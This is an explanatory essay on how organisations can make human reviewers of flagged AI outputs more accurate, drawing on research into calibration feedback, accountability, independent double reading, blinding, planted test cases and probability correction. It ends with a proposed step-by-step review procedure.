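The forecasters had little at stake. They earned $150 or $250 a year for taking part, however accurate they were, and saw their names on a leaderboard. They also had plenty of time, since the average question stayed open for 114 days and they could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. A reviewer with ten minutes for each output may not be able to apply the same lessons.

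### Feedback that people had to use

In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) found that telling people whether each answer was right was not enough to cure overconfidence. Their participants played lawyers predicting whether potential jurors thought that terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. The "jurors" were real respondents to a US survey, and participants saw each one's age, political party, drinking habits, religious attendance and opinion of sex before marriage.

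Most participants could also click a button to see a prediction from a statistical equation, which was right about 74% of the time on new cases. This let the researchers test whether overconfidence keeps people from using a helpful tool.

In the first experiment, half of the 114 students saw the right answer after each of 120 practice cases. When they then judged 60 more cases without feedback, they were no more accurate than the other students and not detectably less overconfident. Among students without the equation, overconfidence was 13 points for those who had received feedback in practice and 15 points for those who had not. Single answers are hard to learn from in a task like this because sensible predictions are often wrong and careless ones are often right.

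The second experiment, with 148 people, tested feedback on calibration. After the practice cases, some participants saw bar graphs comparing their average confidence with the percentage of cases they had got right. One graph covered all the cases, one covered those where they had agreed with the equation, and one covered those where they had disagreed. For each graph, they had to say whether it showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration. The feedback had no detectable effect on their overconfidence or accuracy either.

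In their third experiment, with 75 students, Sieck and Arkes made the feedback harder to ignore. After looking at the graph, students had to answer questions about it from memory. They entered their average confidence and the percentage they had got right, and said whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. They also said in which direction they should adjust their confidence, and by how much. They could go back to the graph, but they could not continue until every answer was correct.

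The researchers first tested this enhanced feedback on a separate group who had no equation. In the main experiment, participants got access to the equation after the feedback.

| | No feedback | Enhanced feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the equation: confidence | 74.6% | 71.1% |
| Without the equation: accuracy | 56.1% | 57.7% |
| With the equation: confidence | 74% | 74% |
| With the equation: accuracy | 64% | 68% |
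| With the equation: share of cases where they looked at it | 48% | 68% |

Without the equation, feedback made students slightly less confident but not detectably more accurate. The drop in confidence is uncertain, because it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction. When students had the equation, feedback made them consult it more often, and their accuracy rose by four points because the equation was better than their own judgment.

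The students who had received the enhanced feedback still overestimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Their average estimate afterwards was 54%, which was 34 percentage points too high.

A reviewer who loses confidence in her judgment may similarly rely more on the filter that flagged the output, which could make her much less accurate. In the queue of 575 flagged outputs, a reviewer who agreed with every alarm would be right 14% of the time. Feedback that makes a reviewer less confident should come with something more reliable to consult, such as the user's original request or a tested checklist.

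High stakes may not make people more willing to use a helpful tool. Sieck and Arkes cite an earlier experiment in which greater motivation made people use a decision rule less. They also describe an emergency room where doctors had an accurate formula for detecting a dangerous heart condition. Once the formula became optional, doctors used it for only 2.8% of patients.

Sieck and Arkes' participants had little at stake, since they received course credit or $10. In a lie-detection experiment, Porter and colleagues tested feedback on people they had also motivated to do well, which few studies have done. Even inaccurate feedback seemed to help.

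More intensive feedback can reduce overconfidence, but the benefit may not carry over to other work. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes a programme in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received feedback on their calibration after each one. Overconfidence fell from about six points to two, with almost all of the improvement after the first session. But people did not improve on tasks with different content. A reviewer who is well calibrated on chemistry questions may therefore need separate feedback on computer code.

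### Arguing against one's own answer

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people become overconfident because they think mainly of reasons why their answer is right. In their first experiment, 68 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten in the usual way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason, which took about three minutes per question.

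Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so overconfidence shrank from 9.1 points to 2.8. More than half of this improvement came from the rise in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kind of reason made the difference. Participants chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons and then stated their confidence.

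| What people wrote | Overconfidence on ordinary questions | Overconfidence after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One reason against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Koriat and colleagues found that calibration, measured by the CI component of the Brier score, improved significantly only among people who wrote a reason against their answer. Average overconfidence fell from 7.4 to 5.2 points, but the drop could easily have been due to chance, and accuracy hardly changed.

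People also found it difficult to argue against themselves. The main analysis left out 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour of their answers, although the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included. When people had to give one reason of each kind, the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason for. A review form with a box for "arguments on both sides" could easily produce the same half-hearted objections.

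Writing a reason in favour of an answer takes effort, but it did not improve calibration. This suggests that a "high risk" label won't make reviewers better calibrated just by getting them to work harder. Koriat and colleagues conclude that extra effort will do little good unless people use it to look for reasons why they might be wrong.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating even the modest benefit of arguing against oneself. Sieck and Arkes report that Fischhoff and a colleague did not find it when people made forecasts, and that an unknown number of unpublished studies also failed to find it. Asking reviewers for a reason against their verdict takes little effort, but an organisation shouldn't count on it to make them less overconfident.

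### Explaining a verdict

Organisations often require a written explanation in serious cases. Psychologists distinguish between *process accountability*, in which people expect to explain how they reached a judgment, and *outcome accountability*, in which they are judged only on whether it was right. Process accountability has mostly worked better in laboratory research, because worrying about results can make people anxious without showing them how to improve.

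In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two kinds of accountability in experiments on judging other people's attitudes. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen report in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that process accountability improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in another, but did not make people more accurate in either. It also led people to use more irrelevant information, which is a particular risk for a reviewer with a long file.

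Hoffmann and colleagues ran two experiments with 144 people in Berlin and 110 in Basel. Participants learned to use the legs, antennae, wings and spots of pictured bugs to estimate how poisonous the bugs were. After 20 of the 250 practice judgments, chosen at random, some participants had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. After every judgment, participants said how far off they expected to be.

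Just after explaining a judgment, people expected their errors to be about 0.2 standard deviations larger. By the next bug, their confidence had returned to its usual level. They were no more accurate during practice or in a later test than people who never had to explain their judgments. Those who gave reasons more often, or gave more informative ones, were not more accurate either.

Participants wrote each explanation after giving their estimate, so writing it could not change that estimate. At most, they may have thought harder about every bug in case they had to explain it. A reviewer who writes her reasons before giving a verdict could still notice a mistake and change her mind. Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest that 20 explanations may have been too few, and that a face-to-face interview might have put more pressure on people. They compared confidence only on a standardised scale,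 so the results don't show whether the drop in confidence brought it closer to people's real accuracy.

A much longer experiment found that outcome accountability worked better. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), 1,850 people forecast world events for ten months after 90 minutes of training. The researchers randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy alone, on good practice alone, or on both. Good practice included updating forecasts often and writing explanations that other forecasters found useful.

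Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the result with a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually, and mainly on later questions, which suggests that people needed time to learn from their results. The outcome group also received accuracy scores about three times a month, so more useful feedback may explain much of its advantage.

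A comparison group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411. But those forecasters also received no feedback or training, and the researchers warn that the group was not well matched with the others. So the experiment is better evidence about which kind of accountability to choose than about whether accountability helps at all. Chang and colleagues also did not report how either kind affected overconfidence.

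The process group did write more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their forecasts after reading 10.6% of the process group's explanations, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's. The changes usually made the readers more accurate, but the process group's explanations didn't improve accuracy more than the outcome group's did. A reviewer who has to justify her verdicts may likewise get better at convincing her manager without being right more often.

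Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted" ones make people more self-critical. Designing a good one is especially hard for safety review. The forecasters always found out what had happened, but a reviewer who blocks an output may never learn whether it was dangerous, and her employer can't hold her accountable for an outcome that nobody checks.

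### More truthful confidence, the same mistakes

The table sets out what each method did and how much the people in the experiment had at stake.

| Method | Overconfidence | Accuracy | What people had at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute warning | Down | Little sign of change | A survey score |
| One-hour forecasting course | Down by about half for people working alone | Up slightly | A leaderboard position |
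| Right answer after each case | No detectable change | No detectable change | Course credit |
| Enhanced calibration feedback | Down | Up only with a helpful tool | Course credit |
| One reason against one's answer | Slightly down, possibly by chance | No detectable change | A volunteer's fee |
| Explaining a judgment afterwards | Not measured; confidence briefly down | No gain | A small bonus |
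| Scores for outcomes instead of process | Not reported | Up | A published score or ranking |

None of these experiments put a stranger's safety or a participant's job at risk. The methods might work better when people take the task more seriously, or worse when they are afraid to admit doubt.

Training that lowers a reviewer's confidence can bring it closer to her actual accuracy without reducing her mistakes. Suppose the reviewer with 575 flagged outputs, who was right 80% of the time but always 90% sure, takes a course and now says she is 80% sure. Her employer now correctly expects 115 mistakes instead of 58, but she still passes the same dangerous outputs and blocks the same harmless ones.

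Her employer can use the new figure to decide how many verdicts need a second opinion, but not which ones. If she is 80% sure of every verdict and there is time to check only 100, a random 100 will include about 20 mistakes. If she could pick out 100 verdicts with only a 50% chance of being right, while about 86% of the rest were right, she would make the same number of mistakes overall, but checking those 100 would cover about 50 of them.

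There is less evidence that training can teach people to distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones. In Sieck and Arkes' third experiment, people were about five points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whether or not they received the enhanced feedback. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a common hypothesis that training mainly improves calibration, while knowledge of the subject improves discrimination. If that is right, an organisation that wants to catch more dangerous chemistry should look for reviewers who know more chemistry, and use calibration training to make their confidence easier to interpret.

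## Independent reviews, withheld information and known-answer cases

An organisation can also change how it handles cases instead of trying to change its reviewers' habits. It can ask several people to judge the same output separately, hide information that might sway them, or slip in outputs whose right answer it already knows. Doctors, forensic scientists and airport security officers have used these methods for years. Good evidence supports some of them, but little of it comes from people reviewing AI outputs.

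### Several judgments made separately

Suppose three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and the organisation follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

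Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of three reviewers is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the cases, but only 10% of the time on a misleading quarter. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 74% of the time. On the misleading cases, the majority is right 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. A unanimous verdict is right 75% of the time, compared with 93% if the reviewers' errors were independent.

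Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested pooling judgments on 182 mammograms that 101 American radiologists had read separately. They drew random groups of radiologists and combined their votes by computer, without discussion. On average, a single radiologist caught 76% of the cancers and gave false alarms on 34% of the healthy women. Groups of five could catch 86% with about as many false alarms, or cut false alarms to 23% while catching about as many cancers. The groups also did better than their best member, though adding people beyond about nine made little difference.

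In the earlier example, 80 of the 575 flagged outputs were dangerous. A reviewer with the average radiologist's hit and false-alarm rates would catch 61 of the dangerous outputs and block 166 harmless ones. Five reviewers who together performed as well as the groups of radiologists could catch 69 without blocking more harmless outputs.

Wolf and colleagues also varied the number of votes needed to call a woman back for more tests. The table applies this idea to three reviewers who make independent errors and each correctly judge 70% of the dangerous outputs and 70% of the harmless ones.

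| Votes needed to block | Dangerous outputs caught | Harmless outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 97% | 66% |
| Two of three | 78% | 22% |
| All three | 34% | 3% |

An organisation could block a possible nerve agent recipe on one reviewer's vote but require two votes to block tax advice. The seriousness of the case would then affect the decision without affecting how reviewers read the evidence.

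Pooling also works when there are more than two possible answers. In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, software combined ranked lists of diagnoses for 1,333 written cases. Under one rule, a diagnosis earned one point for each person who ranked it first, half a point for each who ranked it second, and so on. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*, single diagnosticians were right 46% of the time and groups of ten were right 76% of the time. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that accuracy improved with groups as small as two and that groups of non-specialists did better than individual specialists. Several generalists working separately might be a good substitute for one senior expert.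 But these were online cases, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

Pooling can reduce accuracy when the reviewers differ a lot in skill, as *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found with spine images. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the organisation would do better to follow the best reviewer.

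Wolf and colleagues' most elaborate rule deals with this by weighting each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that person's past accuracy. The best reviewer's vote then counts for 2.2 and the others' for 0.4 each, so she outvotes them both. Confidence is a less dependable weight. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, more confident family doctors were more accurate on written cases, but not when actors played the patients.

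### What the second reader knows

Pooling answers depends on people recording their own before hearing anyone else's, especially since people may conform more on hard tasks when accuracy matters. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied this with records from 1.1 million women in England. Two readers examined every woman's scans, and a third reader or a group settled any disagreement. For about a third of the women, the screening software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

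When the first reader had called a woman back for more tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if that decision was hidden and 33.0% of the time if it was visible. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, hiding the decision made almost no difference. The second readers seem to have deferred only when the first reader had flagged a possible problem, which matters for escalation because every escalated case has already been flagged.

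Hiding the first decision had less effect on the final results. Of the women called back, 22.1% had cancer when the decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 women was about the same. Cooper and colleagues did not assign the two methods at random. First readers also called back fewer women when their decisions would be hidden, although they had no earlier decision to see. This suggests the screening centres differed in other ways.

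Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which nobody settled disagreements between the two readers. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could, but hiding the decision also led to more biopsies of harmless lumps.

Even an independent second reviewer adds false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a second radiologist raised the number of cancers found among 99,013 scans from 616 to 698, and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842. That is about 6.5 more false alarms for each extra cancer. An organisation that blocks an output whenever either reviewer objects should expect a similar kind of trade-off.

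The best trial of giving riskier cases more attention comes from Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or a system in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. The AI-supported system caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

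The radiologists in that trial also had the AI's help reading the scans, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from sorting the scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists could not see the AI's result. Scans with a high AI score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. That system also did better than ordinary double reading, so a high AI score can be useful whether or not the first reviewers see it.

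### Showing the evidence before the context

*Linear sequential unmasking* limits what a forensic examiner knows at each stage. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene, marks its features and records her confidence. She then sees the suspect's print, and the rules limit how much she may change her analysis afterwards. This would have made it harder for the FBI's examiners to read details of Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint back into the print from Madrid. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory moved towards such an approach partly because of that error. Some laboratories also divide the work, so that a case manager has all the case information and the examiner gets only what she needs.

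There is good evidence that the information these procedures hide can sway people. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners in which researchers shuffled the order of computer search results. Examiners spent longer on whichever print appeared at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was.

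In their own experiment, Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a criminal's face with three similar faces. The researchers randomly assigned the three faces made-up computer scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the highest score as the most similar (4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.20 for the face with the lowest score), but they were no more likely to pick it as the criminal. In a second task, the researchers described one man, chosen at random, as having committed similar crimes before, and people picked that man most often. Most participants failed a memory check about the details, so the study may misjudge how strongly such details affect people who read a file closely.

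Evidence that the whole procedure makes experts more accurate is harder to find. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025), which describes a pilot with document examiners, reports that very few laboratories have introduced substantial measures against bias. In *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science*, a South Australian laboratory assessed the risk of bias across its departments and described the benefit of more measures as limited.

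Context can also be useful. *Radiology reporting* describes a small study in which five radiologists were 77% accurate without any information about the patient and 80% accurate with it. They always had the information the second time, so practice may explain some of the gain. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* cites one study in which missing information did not harm readings of abdominal scans and another in which having it improved readings of stroke scans.

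### Should the reviewer see the risk label?

A "high risk" label carries a hint that the output is dangerous and a warning about the harm a mistake would do. It may also include the kind of danger, which a reviewer usually needs to know. She can't properly check a chemistry answer, for example, without knowing what to look for. A coordinator can give her this information in a neutral question, such as whether the instructions would produce a toxic gas.

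The hint is evidence if the filter is reasonably accurate, but the coordinator can add it after the reviewer has answered. If the reviewer sees it first, nobody can tell how much of her answer came from the output and how much from the hint.

How much harm a mistake would do should affect the decision, but the reviewer doesn't have to be the one who takes it into account. Suppose she gives only her probability p that the output is dangerous. If releasing a dangerous output does R times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the organisation should block the output when

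p > 1/(1 + R)

The threshold is 50% for R = 1 and 4.8% for R = 20. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that an output is dangerous can honestly say so in both cases, but the organisation should block the output only in the second.

Letting each examiner's feelings set the threshold for declaring a match is risky. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* gives the example of a fingerprint examiner who becomes more willing to declare a match after seeing photographs of murder victims. It also describes an analysis by Bill Thompson in which such lower thresholds markedly increased the risk of convicting innocent people.

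Hiding the label achieves little if every case in the reviewer's queue comes from the filter, because she will know that each one was flagged. The organisation would have to mix in some routine outputs. Reviewing 100 of them at ten minutes each would take about 17 extra hours.

### Known-answer cases in real work

Many airports test their security officers on the job. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Real weapons are so rare that officers could go months without seeing one, so the added images keep them alert and show which officers miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require the system. They also found that about a quarter of the images had visible flaws, which might let officers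 recognise the test.

The Houston Forensic Science Center does something similar with entire cases. Its quality staff prepare mock evidence, package it as the police would and send it through the laboratory. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts recognised only about 6% of 901 completed cases as tests, and that all the results were satisfactory.

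"Satisfactory" results can still include many inconclusive answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports results for examiners who compare bullets and cartridge cases to see whether they came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the true matches and 74% of the non-matches. The laboratory had deliberately chosen difficult evidence and did not count these answers as errors. A court would still want to know that the examiners ruled out only about a quarter of the non-matches.

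A commercial test in 2023, described in Scurich and Albright's *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026), produced much worse results. Examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One bullet was easy to rule out. On the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match 19% of the time and answered "inconclusive" about half the time. Excluding the inconclusive answers raises the false-match rate to 37%.

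Some of those examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. This can happen with any set of test cases in which the answer is usually the same. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, trainees and novices declared more false matches when 90% of the pairs matched than when half did. Reviewers may learn to block too much if most of an organisation's planted outputs are dangerous, but if hardly any are, the organisation will learn little about how many dangerous outputs its reviewers miss.

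A reasonable compromise is to plant both dangerous and harmless outputs, report the results separately, and keep the planted cases a small part of the queue. Houston aimed to make planted cases 5% of its firearms work. At that rate, a queue of 575 would contain about 29 planted outputs, enough to estimate a reviewer's accuracy only to within about 15 percentage points. To get within five points, the organisation would need about 250 planted outputs, or between eight and nine such queues. It could get there sooner by combining the results of several reviewers.

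The planted outputs must also be as hard to judge as the real ones. Scurich and Albright report that the president of the company that sells the bullet tests acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Even in a well-meaning organisation, the outputs whose answers are known for sure tend to be the ones that were easiest to settle. The organisation could take some of its planted outputs from past cases that specialists resolved only after a long investigation.

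An organisation could also use known-answer cases to test how a "high risk" label affects its own reviewers, by choosing at random which reviewers see the label on each case. With 250 independent judgments in each group, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about seven percentage points.

### Correcting stated confidence

Once an organisation knows how often its reviewers are right, it can correct their probabilities instead of asking them to change. Mandel and Barnes did this for the underconfident Canadian intelligence analysts with the formula

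t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

where f is the stated probability, t is the corrected one, and a controls the strength of the correction. The formula raises the stated odds to the power a. If a is above 1, probabilities move away from 50%, and if it is below 1, they move towards it. A stated 50% never changes.

Mandel and Barnes tried values of a from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into 92%, worked best. It reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and the true frequencies, measured as the square root of CI, from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They also tried replacing each forecast with the nearest value on the analysts' own scale, and the gap was still only 4.6 points. But that version turns 90% into complete certainty, which would be unwise to report to a minister.

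Correcting for overconfidence requires a value of a below 1. When a = 0.5, the correction takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The correction can change the organisation's decision. If a reviewer says there is a 2% chance that an output is dangerous, the corrected figure is 12.5%. If the organisation blocks outputs with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, it would release this one on her figure and block it on the corrected one.

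The right value of a depends on the judges and the cases. Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own record. Applying a = 2.2 to overconfident reviewers' estimates would make those estimates worse, turning a stated 90% into more than 99%. Combining opinions also changes the right value. The three colleagues in the earlier example were each 80% sure of a coup, and raising their average to the 98% that their combined evidence supported would take a = 3. If all three had relied on the same evidence, no correction would be necessary.

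Changes in the base rate cause a problem that no value of a can fix. In the queue of 575, the reviewer who was right 80% of the time said she was 90% sure of every verdict. Her "dangerous" verdicts were right 39% of the time and her "harmless" verdicts 96% of the time, yet the formula would give both the same corrected confidence. For a reviewer like her, who ignores the base rate, a better correction is

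odds of danger = base-rate odds × (stated odds)ᵃ

The base-rate odds in the queue are 16 to 99. With a = 0.63, her stated odds of 9 to 1 (90%) shrink to 4 to 1. Multiplying these by the base-rate odds gives corrected odds of 64 to 99, or 39%. When she says 10%, the corrected figure is 4%. Both corrected figures match her record.

If the organisation used this correction on unfiltered outputs, where the base-rate odds are 1 to 99, her "90% dangerous" would mean about 4%. For the 2% case, the first formula gave 12.5%, but this one gives 1.4%, so the organisation would release the output. An organisation should therefore estimate its correction on cases with the same base rate and difficulty as those it will apply it to, then check it on separate cases.

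Neither formula improves a reviewer's discrimination, because both keep her cases in the same order, from least to most likely to be dangerous.

### A "cannot tell" answer that leads somewhere

A reviewer who has to choose between "safe" and "dangerous" will sometimes guess. One examiner who took the 2023 bullet test believed that his laboratory no longer allowed "inconclusive" and gave the nearest definite answer instead. Scurich and Albright point out that laboratories need to say clearly when "inconclusive" is acceptable.

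They also need to say what happens next. At the Houston laboratory, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" must record why, and a second examiner checks the decision. Airports go further by collecting new evidence. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that a suspicious bag is typically tested for explosives and searched by hand. A reviewer's "cannot tell" could lead to a phone call to the customer, a test of the code in an isolated environment or a question to a chemist.

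Suppose that releasing a dangerous output does 20 units of harm and blocking a harmless one does 1 unit. A further check always gives the right answer, but the delay and staff time it takes count as 0.3 units of harm. If the chance of danger is p, the expected harm is 20p from releasing the output and 1 − p from blocking it. The check does the least expected harm when p is between 1.5% and 70%. The organisation should release the output below that range and block it above. The range shrinks as the check takes more time or becomes less reliable, and disappears once the delay and staff time count as about 0.95 units.

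Reviewers can also overuse the answer. If they gave it as often as the Houston examiners did, for 31% of the dangerous outputs and 74% of the harmless ones, 391 of the 575 flagged outputs would need a further check. Scurich and Albright suggest collecting a confidence rating for every judgment instead of relying on the "inconclusive" category. A reviewer could give her probability and also name the fact that would settle the question. The organisation would then know whether she was close to a decision, and could see from the known-answer cases whether she had needed help.

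### One procedure for an escalated output

The table combines these methods in the order an organisation would use them. "Tested" means researchers have tried the step with people judging AI outputs or actions. "Borrowed" means the evidence or practice comes from another field.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. A coordinator gives the reviewers the output, the user's request and the source material, but no AI explanation | Tested: people checking extracted facts missed more errors with an AI's explanation than with source passages |
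| 2. The coordinator hides the alarm and the risk label, and mixes in some routine outputs | Borrowed from forensic science |
| 3. Two reviewers separately record the probability that the output is dangerous | Borrowed from breast screening |
| 4. A reviewer who cannot tell names the missing fact, and the coordinator finds it out | Borrowed from forensic science and airport security |
| 5. The reviewers see the filter's reasons and may change their answers only if they name something they had missed; the coordinator keeps both answers | Borrowed from forensic science |
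| 6. The coordinator corrects the probabilities, using the reviewers' record on comparable cases | Borrowed from intelligence forecasting |
| 7. The coordinator compares each probability with a threshold set in advance for that level of harm | Untested with reviewers |
| 8. If the two probabilities fall on different sides of the threshold, a third reviewer decides | Borrowed from breast screening |
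| 9. The organisation plants known-answer cases throughout the queue | Tested: Anthropic used planted commands to measure how often people refused them |
| 10. It shows the risk label on a random half of the planted cases and compares the results | Untested |

Nobody appears to have tested all these steps together. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on each of the 575 outputs, the reviews would take about 192 hours in total, so an organisation might use the full procedure only where a mistake would do the most harm.

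Urgent cases need a default while the reviews are pending. An organisation can hold an AI agent's command to delete a customer's records until the reviewers have finished. But when a nurse asks about an overdose, delaying the answer may be more dangerous than giving it after a single review, so one reviewer may have to decide at once. The second reviewer can still judge the case afterwards without seeing the first verdict, which at least adds to the record of how often urgent decisions are right.
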